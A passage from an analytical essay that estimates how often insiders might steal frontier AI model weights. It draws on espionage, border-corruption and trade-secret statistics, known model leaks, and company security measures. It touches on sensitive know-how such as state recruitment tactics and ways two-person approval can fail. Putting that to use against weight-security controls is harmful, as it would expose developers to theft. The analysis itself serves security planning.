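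A leak of this kind is likely when many people hold copies, even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. To use invented numbers, if 2,000 people had the files and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model from Mistral, a French AI company, to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. In July 2024, a copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model appeared online about a day before Meta released the weights to everyone, so the leak did little damage.

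The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model had authorised access, and they meet the definition of a malicious insider if they knew they were breaking the terms. Their situation was very different from an employee's because they kept the files on their own machines, where the developer couldn't monitor them, and probably saw little risk of prison. They may also have thought of the leak as a favour to other researchers. Vetted staff working on a company's most valuable model should leak far less often, but the cases show that some people will give weights away without being paid.

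These leaks became known because the leakers published the files, so the number of such cases says very little about secret theft.

### What companies and outside assessors report

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security identifies 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights. Several depend on insiders, including bribery, blackmail and placing a candidate in a job. The study also defines five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. RAND found that hundreds or thousands of people could read the weights at some AI companies. It recommends reducing that number, keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and setting up programmes to detect malicious insiders.

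RAND's experts judged which attacks could succeed but did not estimate how often employees attempt them. Their findings are more useful for the denominator of the base rate, because they suggest how many people have been in a position to steal.

Gladstone AI, a small American company, spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of leading AI companies, for a report that the US State Department commissioned and that became public in March 2024. Many technical staff privately thought that their employers' security could not resist a sustained attempt at theft by a sophisticated attacker. These people knew the systems, but they spoke anonymously, and Gladstone was arguing for strict new government controls. Their opinions are also two and a half years old. They are evidence that theft was possible, but nobody can use them to estimate how often it happened.

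When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a stricter security standard for the model, meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies and most employees. Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop the most capable states or what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access.

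To hinder malicious insiders, Anthropic required a second person to approve access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Requiring a second person helps a lot if dishonesty is rare and independent. If two colleagues each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being corrupt, the chance that both were would be 1 in 100 million. It helps much less if one of them recruits the other, as American spies have often done, or if the second person approves requests without reading them.

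Still, the policy left out the people whose base rate matters most, those who need the system for their jobs. A company can't easily stop them from misusing it, so it has to rely partly on their honesty and on the chance of catching them afterwards.

### What is known about vetting

The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had tightened staff screening because of concern about Chinese espionage. A year later it reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see its most sensitive projects and added fingerprint checks at some doors. The leading companies don't publish what their background checks cover, how many candidates they turn away or how many employees they have dismissed for taking secrets.

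A private employer can check a candidate's qualifications, references and criminal record, but it can't normally search intelligence files for foreign contacts, and US law forbids it from rejecting people because of their national origin. Its checks are therefore likely narrower than a Top Secret investigation, which itself probably reduces the betrayal rate only modestly.

Neither Ding nor Alfozan is a US citizen, so neither was eligible for a clearance, and PERSEREC's database would exclude both. This limits the use of its rates for AI companies, which hire from all over the world. The two cases don't show that foreign staff are more likely to steal, because one is unproven, nobody has published the number of foreign employees with comparable access, and investigators may look harder at a suspect with ties abroad.

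### What an absence of known thefts can show

Suppose that 1,000 people have had access to the weights of closed frontier models throughout the four years since late 2022. The headcount is an assumption, since no company publishes one, but it is in the range that RAND's findings suggest. They would have worked 4,000 person-years without a known theft. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is:

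**3 ÷ 4,000 person-years = 750 per million person-years**

The table shows how likely such a clean record would be at some of the rates from other workforces, assuming that those rates apply to weight theft and that every theft would have become known.

| Source of the rate | Rate per million | Expected thefts in 4,000 person-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret holders since 1990, known spies | 0.9 | 0.004 | 99.6% |
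| Top Secret holders since 1990, if one spy in five becomes known | 4.5 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Top Secret holders in the 1980s, if one in twenty becomes known | 78 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Border staff, all corruption, fiscal 2021–2022 | 94 | 0.4 | 69% |
| Border staff, mission-compromising corruption, fiscal 2005–2012 | 243 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Border staff, all corruption, fiscal 2005–2012 | 340 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Ponemon's malicious incidents | 390 | 1.6 | 21% |

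Four clean years would not be surprising at any of these rates. A clean record is 2.6 times as likely at the corrected Top Secret rate of 4.5 per million as at the border rate of 243, so it should move a planner's estimate slightly towards the lower rate. The record clearly excludes only extreme rates, such as the 6,300 malicious incidents per million that Ponemon's average implies for a company with 1,000 employees.

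The limit depends on the headcount. With 5,000 people, it would be 150 per million, low enough to exclude the border rates from 2005 to 2012 but not the later rate. With 200 people, it would be 3,750 per million.

The limit rises further if some thefts would have stayed secret. If only half of all thefts would have become public, the limit for 1,000 people is 1,500 per million, and if only one in five would have, it is 3,750. A company that lost its best model would have strong reasons to keep quiet, because the news could alarm investors and customers. Recent thefts may also not have been discovered yet. Google took about a year and a half to catch Ding. If a weight theft took as long to surface, the last 18 months would provide almost no evidence, leaving 2,500 useful person-years and a limit of 1,200 per million.

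Even if the company noticed and announced every theft, a group of 1,000 people would need about 12 years without a theft to bring the limit down to the border rate of 243 per million. Bringing it down to the corrected rate for Top Secret holders would take more than 650 years without a theft.

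## Applying the rates to researchers with access to model weights

Nobody has measured how often researchers steal model weights, so any estimate has to start from another group's rate and adjust it. Cleared government staff appear to commit a few thefts per million people a year, while technology employees appear to steal trade secrets at a rate of tens or more per million. Adjusting the cleared-staff rate for the ways AI researchers differ from that group gives a middle estimate of about 50 per million a year. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people with access has a 22% chance of at least one theft in five years, though anything from about 4% to 68% is plausible.

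### Cleared staff or technology employees

Cleared staff are a natural starting point because they guard things foreign governments want. A stolen frontier model would also be most useful to a buyer who can ignore American courts, such as a foreign government. A US company that ran a rival's model would risk a lawsuit and a criminal case. Clearance records also include a count of the people who could have offended, which records of corporate theft lack. If one spy in five becomes known, the estimated true rate of spying among Top Secret holders since 1990 is 4.5 per million a year.

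The objection to applying these rates to AI researchers is that cleared staff are an unusual group of vetted citizens who know the government hunts for spies. The researchers work for private companies that compete for each other's staff, and many are not American.

Technology employees who steal trade secrets resemble AI researchers more closely. They do similar work, move between similar employers and often steal for a new job or a start-up, as Linwei Ding did at Google. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) analysed court filings on 276 people charged between 1996 and 2020 under the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors charged about 16 people a year in the first three years of the Trump administration. About 70% of defendants across the whole period were convicted of trade secret theft, which suggests about 11 such convictions a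 year. Assuming 10 million people in the US work with technical secrets, the known rate is about 1.1 convictions per million workers a year.

Most thefts never lead to a federal conviction, because employers miss them, handle them privately or sue. The fraction that does is unknown. The true rate is about 23 per million a year if one theft in 20 ends in a conviction, and about 110 if one in 100 does.

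A more serious objection is that most of these thieves took something easier to carry and use than model weights. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, points out that the law covers an employee who copies files he was allowed to use and takes them to his next job. He can use them there without anyone noticing. Nobody copies terabytes of weights out of habit, and a new employer could hardly run a rival's model in secret for long. In Kim's later data, 42% of defendants allegedly stole for an American person or company, and few such recipients would dare to use stolen weights.

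The estimate below therefore starts from the Top Secret rate, which has a real denominator, and uses the trade-secret figures as a check.

### How AI researchers differ from cleared staff

AI companies can't vet people as thoroughly as the government does, but refusing risky applicants probably changes the rate by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5. Weaker penalties might matter more. Kim found that half of the convicted defendants with Western names received probation and no prison time. Famous spies go to prison for decades, but lesser ones often get shorter sentences. Herbig describes Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory who received 37 months for selling data about the network that controls military satellites to an undercover FBI agent. Jeffrey Charlton, a retired Lockheed engineer, received two years for offering to sell documents on Navy stealth programmes. The difference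 in punishment is therefore smaller than the famous cases suggest, and a multiplier of 1 to 3 for it seems reasonable.

A leading model may attract more effort from foreign states than most Top Secret material does. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) compiles 164 publicly known attempts to steal American companies' secrets, including by hacking, and attributes 79% of them to China. Semiconductors were the most frequent target. Of the industries that spies targeted, 88% had both civilian and military uses, as AI does, compared with 47% of all industries.

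States also have methods that a commercial rival lacks. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, described some of them to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. A state can threaten an employee's relatives, or train a strong candidate and send him to apply for a job. It can also ask an employee for small favours that break minor rules, then threaten to report them. But foreign services already use such methods on Top Secret holders, so the starting rate includes part of this effect. The known rate is about six times as high among Top Secret holders as among other cleared people, and it could plausibly rise by up to a further tenfold for an exceptionally valuable target. There may be no increase if states find it easier to hack AI companies than to recruit their staff.

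A thief needs to copy the weights only once, whereas about half of the Americans who began spying after 1990 continued for at least a year, and every delivery gave investigators another chance to catch them. If each delivery carried an independent 10% risk of discovery, a spy who planned ten would face a 65% risk, compared with 10% for someone who planned one. More people should be willing to steal at the lower risk, and a single theft takes less resolve than years of deception. However, a stolen model goes out of date, so a buyer who wants to keep up would need further thefts. Multiplying the base rate by 1 to 3 covers these possibilities. Brief thefts are also harder to discover, so a clean record is less reassuring.

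Frequent job changes should raise the rate as well. In the CERT collection, 56% of the 48 best-documented thefts happened within a month of the thief's resignation. If AI researchers leave their jobs twice as often as the people in those companies did, and thefts around departures double as a result, the rate rises by 56%. The spies Orr and Charlton also put documents aside when they were about to lose access. A researcher who leaves without a copy of the weights is no longer a risk, though, because nobody can memorise them. No AI company publishes turnover among staff who can reach weights, so a multiplier of 1 to 2 is a guess based on the CERT cases.

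High pay probably lowers the rate a little. Money was the main motive for 25 of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, so even if good salaries had stopped all of them, the rate would have fallen by only 37%. Orr sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000, but Nevo values a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a buyer could offer far more than any employer pays. Herbig found that 68% of recent spies received no payment, partly because the FBI stopped some of them first. The multiplier for pay is therefore between about 0.6 and 1.

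Some researchers have strong beliefs about AI that could lead them to leak. According to Nevo, a skilled recruiter builds a story around what the target already believes. An employee who thinks AI should belong to everyone might hear from a group that claims to share that aim. One who thinks AI is dangerous might meet someone posing as a journalist who wants to warn the public about a model's abilities. The people who leaked Meta's LLaMA and an early Mistral model seem to have given the weights away without being paid.

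Past scandals give a rough idea of how often people expose secrets on principle. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated yearly rates from three secrets that came out. He found at least 4 leaks per million people a year for the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, and about the same for the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated. The rate for flawed forensic work at the FBI was 245 per million. Grimes counted everyone who might have known, which biases the estimates downward, but he used only secrets that came out, which biases them upward.

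Exposing wrongdoing also differs from releasing a model. A researcher who fears what a model can do has good reason to keep its weights secret, and would more likely leak a document about it. One who believes in openness would probably publish the weights, but no employee is known to have done that with a closed frontier model. Researchers' beliefs might double the rate or leave it unchanged.

Monitoring helps the company because weights are harder to copy unnoticed than documents. RAND notes that most uses of weights don't require the ability to read the whole file, so a company can let researchers run and study a model through an interface that makes copying difficult. Nevo also suggests arrangements in which no single person can copy the weights. Few outsiders know how well companies apply such measures, so a multiplier of 0.3 to 1 allows for both strong and weak monitoring.

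| Difference from Top Secret holders | Effect on the rate | Rough multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thorough vetting | Raises it | 1.1–1.5 | Refusal rates and spies' histories |
| Weaker penalties | Raises it | 1–3 | Sentences, but no measure of deterrence |
| More valuable target, more recruitment | Raises it | 1–10 | Differences between clearance levels |
| One copying act is enough | Raises it | 1–3 | Length of spying careers |
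| Frequent job changes | Raises it | 1–2 | Timing of corporate thefts |
| High pay | Lowers it | 0.6–1 | Spies' motives |
| Beliefs about openness or danger | Raises it | 1–2 | Known leaks |
| Closer monitoring | Lowers it | 0.3–1 | Size and location of the files |

Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.2, and multiplying all the high ones gives 540, but the true values are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true multiplier, and the errors are independent, the combined multiplier is about 10, with a 90% range of roughly 2 to 50. Multiplying 4.5 per million by this gives about 50 per million a year, with a range of 9 to 230.

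The trade-secret calculation gave 23 to 110 per million, which overlaps with this range. The overlap is only weak support for the range, because both estimates depend on guesses. The absence of known thefts is not enough to confirm or reject either estimate, because at 50 per million per year, a group of 1,000 people would have an 82% chance of going four years without a theft.

### Nationality and biased prosecution

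The table has no row for nationality. PERSEREC's database covers only US citizens, so it can't show whether foreign staff betray secrets more or less often. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a wider count of 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes on US soil from 1990 to 2019. The yearly rate was 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents (0.45 per million), about six times the rate of 1 in 13.1 million for native-born residents (0.08 per million).

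Most of the people Nowrasteh counted were not insiders. Government was the victim in 83% of cases, and about two thirds of those were violations of arms export law. More than half of the people counted were therefore arms export offenders, including smugglers who sold weapons to Mexican drug cartels. Private firms were the victims in only 16% of cases.

Dividing by all residents also ignores who has the opportunity to offend. Engineers have access to their company's secrets, and immigrants may make up a much larger share of engineers than of residents. Nowrasteh's rates imply that about a fifth of the people in his denominator were foreign-born. If foreign-born people had instead been 40% of those with an opportunity to offend, the same cases would imply that their rate was 2.3 times that of native-born people. At 60%, the two rates would be equal.

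Investigators' and prosecutors' decisions also affect the count. In Kim's 2018 study, people of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants in trade secret cases up to 2009 and 52% afterwards. Kim could not rule out a real change in who was stealing secrets. But the government was also looking harder for theft that benefited China, which tends to increase the number of cases found.

Kim's 2021 study found that 26% of defendants with Asian names, compared with 11% of those with Western names, were never convicted of anything or were convicted only of lying to investigators or a similar offence. The share among Asian Americans was about one in three. Kim describes these people as possibly innocent, though prosecutors can also drop a case because a court has excluded key evidence. Removing all such defendants would reduce an apparent sixfold difference only to about fivefold. Unequal investigation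 could have a much larger effect, but nobody knows how many thieves of other backgrounds went unnoticed.

The Justice Department issued press releases about 80% of the defendants with Asian names and 51% of those with Western names, so a researcher who relied on press releases would overstate the ratio of Asian-named to Western-named defendants by a factor of about 1.6.

Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, tested for prejudice more directly, using 253 cases. If prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, their cases should fail about equally often whatever the defendant's background. Cases against people with Chinese names more often ended in dismissal or acquittal. The alleged victims' share prices also reacted less when the defendant was of Chinese descent, which suggests that investors thought those thefts less serious. Fang and Li conclude that prejudice may have influenced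 the decision to charge.

Another possible explanation is that prosecutors file charges early, on weaker evidence, when they fear that a suspect will leave the country. Kim raises this possibility, but he found that only one of 249 defendants released on bail fled. In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, Mulvenon criticises Kim's methods and argues that nationality, rather than ethnicity, matters in cases connected with China. Even if Mulvenon is right about who steals, Kim's results suggest that some of the weakest prosecutions were against American citizens.

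Nationality affects a group estimate less than several rows in the table do. If foreign-born staff offended six times as often as native-born staff, a workforce that was half foreign-born would have 3.5 times the native-born rate. Nationality is almost useless for predicting whether an individual will steal. If that workforce averaged 50 offenders per million each year, the foreign-born rate would be 86 per million, so more than 99.99% of foreign-born staff would steal nothing in a given year. A state may well approach people whose relatives live within its reach, which is a reason to help employees report threats but is not evidence that a particular employee is disloyal.

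### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose that N people each steal at a rate of r per year. Over T years, the expected number of thefts is rNT. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is:

**P = 1 − e^(−rNT)**

If 1,000 people have access for five years and the rate is 100 thefts per million people per year, the expected number of thefts is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The table applies the same formula to a wider range of rates over five years.

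| Rate per million a year | 100 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (all cleared people since 1990, known spies) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 2 (the same, if one spy in five becomes known) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 (close to recent border corruption) | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 1,000 (a very high rate) | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |

When the chance of at least one malicious insider is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of people counted. Including people who lack access to the weights can therefore greatly inflate the estimate. If a company employs 5,000 people but only 100 can copy the weights, applying a rate of 100 per million to the whole staff gives 92%, while the correct figure, based on the 100 with access, is 5%.

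Grimes uses a similar formula but caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. The two versions agree closely when the expected number is far below one. If the group changes in size, its total person-years should replace NT. Grimes (2016) makes an equivalent change to his formula in *Correction*.

The borrowed rates also include failed attempts. Of the people who began spying after 1990, 72% passed something on, and Kao and Tadepalli found that 77% of the attempts in their data succeeded. If three quarters of attempts to steal weights succeeded, a group of 1,000 people with an annual rate of 50 attempts per million people would have about a 17% chance of a completed theft over five years, compared with a 22% chance of any attempt.

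Nevo gets a much more alarming result with the same kind of arithmetic. He doubts that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees and be 98% sure that each would not steal the weights. Even if they could, the chance that none of the 50 would steal the weights is 0.98^50, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a leak.

The calculation is correct, but 98% is a very low level of trust. A 2% chance of theft over five years is a rate of about 4,000 per million a year, higher than the rate at which the border agency dismisses staff for any reason. At Nevo's figure, about 20 of every 1,000 people with access would steal within five years. An executive who knew nothing about an employee except the 50 per million estimate could be 99.97% confident that the employee would not steal in that time. Nevo's example shows that small doubts add up across a group, but it isn't evidence of how large those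 doubts should be.

A planner who can't choose between two rates should calculate the risk at each and average the risks. Suppose 2 and 1,000 malicious insiders per million people per year seem equally likely. Among 1,000 people over five years, the chance of at least one malicious insider is 1% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher, for an average of 50%. Averaging the rates first gives 501 per million and a chance of 92%, which is far too high.

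### Why an average misleads for a small, targeted group

An accurate average rate for millions of people can be badly wrong for some of them. If a million cleared people produce two spies a year, the average annual rate is 2 per million. But if one of those spies comes from a group of 1,000 whom foreign services especially want to recruit, the rate is 1,000 per million in that group and about 1 per million among everyone else.

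Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was such a group. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, names four people there who spied for the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates from a graph of contractors' staff that Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most. The National Park Service's *History & Culture* gives the town's population as 6,000 by 1945, which includes people who never saw secret information. Four spies among 2,000 to 6,000 people is a rate of between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,500.

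The rate is much lower for the whole bomb project. It had 125,310 employees at its peak, and Wellerstein estimates that, because of high turnover, about half a million people worked on it by the end of the war. The same four spies are 1 in 31,000 of the peak workforce and 1 in about 120,000 of everyone who worked on the project. Most of those people built or ran factories and could not have described the bomb.

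Over about two and a half years, the Los Alamos figures imply 270 to 800 spies per million person-years. That is far above the Top Secret rate, but applying it directly to an AI company would be a mistake. The laboratory is famous partly because it had spies, so choosing it as the example makes spying look more common. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time and could draw on people who believed in communism. The case shows that a small group with an extraordinary secret can have a rate hundreds of times the average, though not that every such group will.

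The count also took decades to complete. According to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), the public knew of only two Los Alamos spies until 1995, when the release of the Venona cables exposed Hall. Seborer's name became public in 2019, although the FBI had learned about him from an informant in 1955, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. An analyst using public sources in 1994 would have calculated half of today's rate.

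Corporate espionage is also concentrated in certain companies and industries. More than half of Kao and Tadepalli's cases involved theft from one of the three largest public companies in an industry, and more than three quarters occurred in industries that thieves had targeted repeatedly. Larger companies have more employees, so the rate per employee may differ less than this suggests. Thefts from famous companies also attract more publicity, so they may be overrepresented. Even so, a leading AI company should expect more attention from thieves than an average employer of engineers.

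Recruiters choose individuals as well as companies. Ana Montes openly criticised American policy in Central America while working in a clerical job at the Justice Department. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and she passed it secrets from inside the US intelligence community from 1985 to 2001. Recruiters look for people with access and a reason to say yes, so applying an average rate to every employee hides differences in risk.

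The formula still holds when some members of a group are more likely to steal than others. If thefts are independent, the chance of at least one depends only on the sum of the members' rates. The error comes from using an average rate taken from outside the group.

Betrayals are not always independent. Greenglass was the brother of Ethel Rosenberg, who was executed with her husband for espionage, and American spies have often recruited people close to them. If people always stole in pairs, an expected 0.5 thieves would mean an expected 0.25 pairs, and the chance of any theft would fall from 39% to 22%. For a given rate, links between offenders therefore make a theft less likely than the formula suggests, but they also weaken any rule that requires a second person's approval.

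### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from the middle estimate of 50 per million per year, applied to 1,000 people over five years, which gives a 22% chance of at least one theft. Each row changes only one assumption, except the first, which replaces the whole estimate with an unadjusted rate from another group.

| Assumption | Low case | Chance | High case | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
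| Comparison group | Top Secret holders, 4.5 per million | 2% | Border staff, 243 per million | 70% |
| People with access | 100 | 2% | 5,000 | 71% |
| Share of cleared spies who become known | One half | 10% | One twentieth | 63% |
| Value of the target and recruitment | Multiplier of 1 | 8% | Multiplier of 10 | 55% |
| Monitoring | Multiplier of 0.3 | 13% | Multiplier of 1 | 37% |
| Penalties | Multiplier of 1 | 13% | Multiplier of 3 | 35% |
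| Pay | Multiplier of 0.6 | 18% | Multiplier of 1 | 28% |
| Vetting | Multiplier of 1.1 | 19% | Multiplier of 1.5 | 25% |

The choice of comparison group and the number of people with access matter most. A company can count the people who can copy its weights, but it has to judge which group they resemble. The border rate is the better guide if foreign states pursue AI researchers as persistently as smugglers pursue border officers, while the Top Secret rate is closer if those states mostly rely on hacking.

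A company can also reduce the number of people with access. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 would lower the chance of a theft from 22% to about 2% if the rate per person stayed the same. The rate might rise, because a foreign service that had spread its effort over 1,000 people could concentrate on the remaining 100. If that tripled the rate, the chance of a theft would be about 7%, still less than a third of the original 22%.
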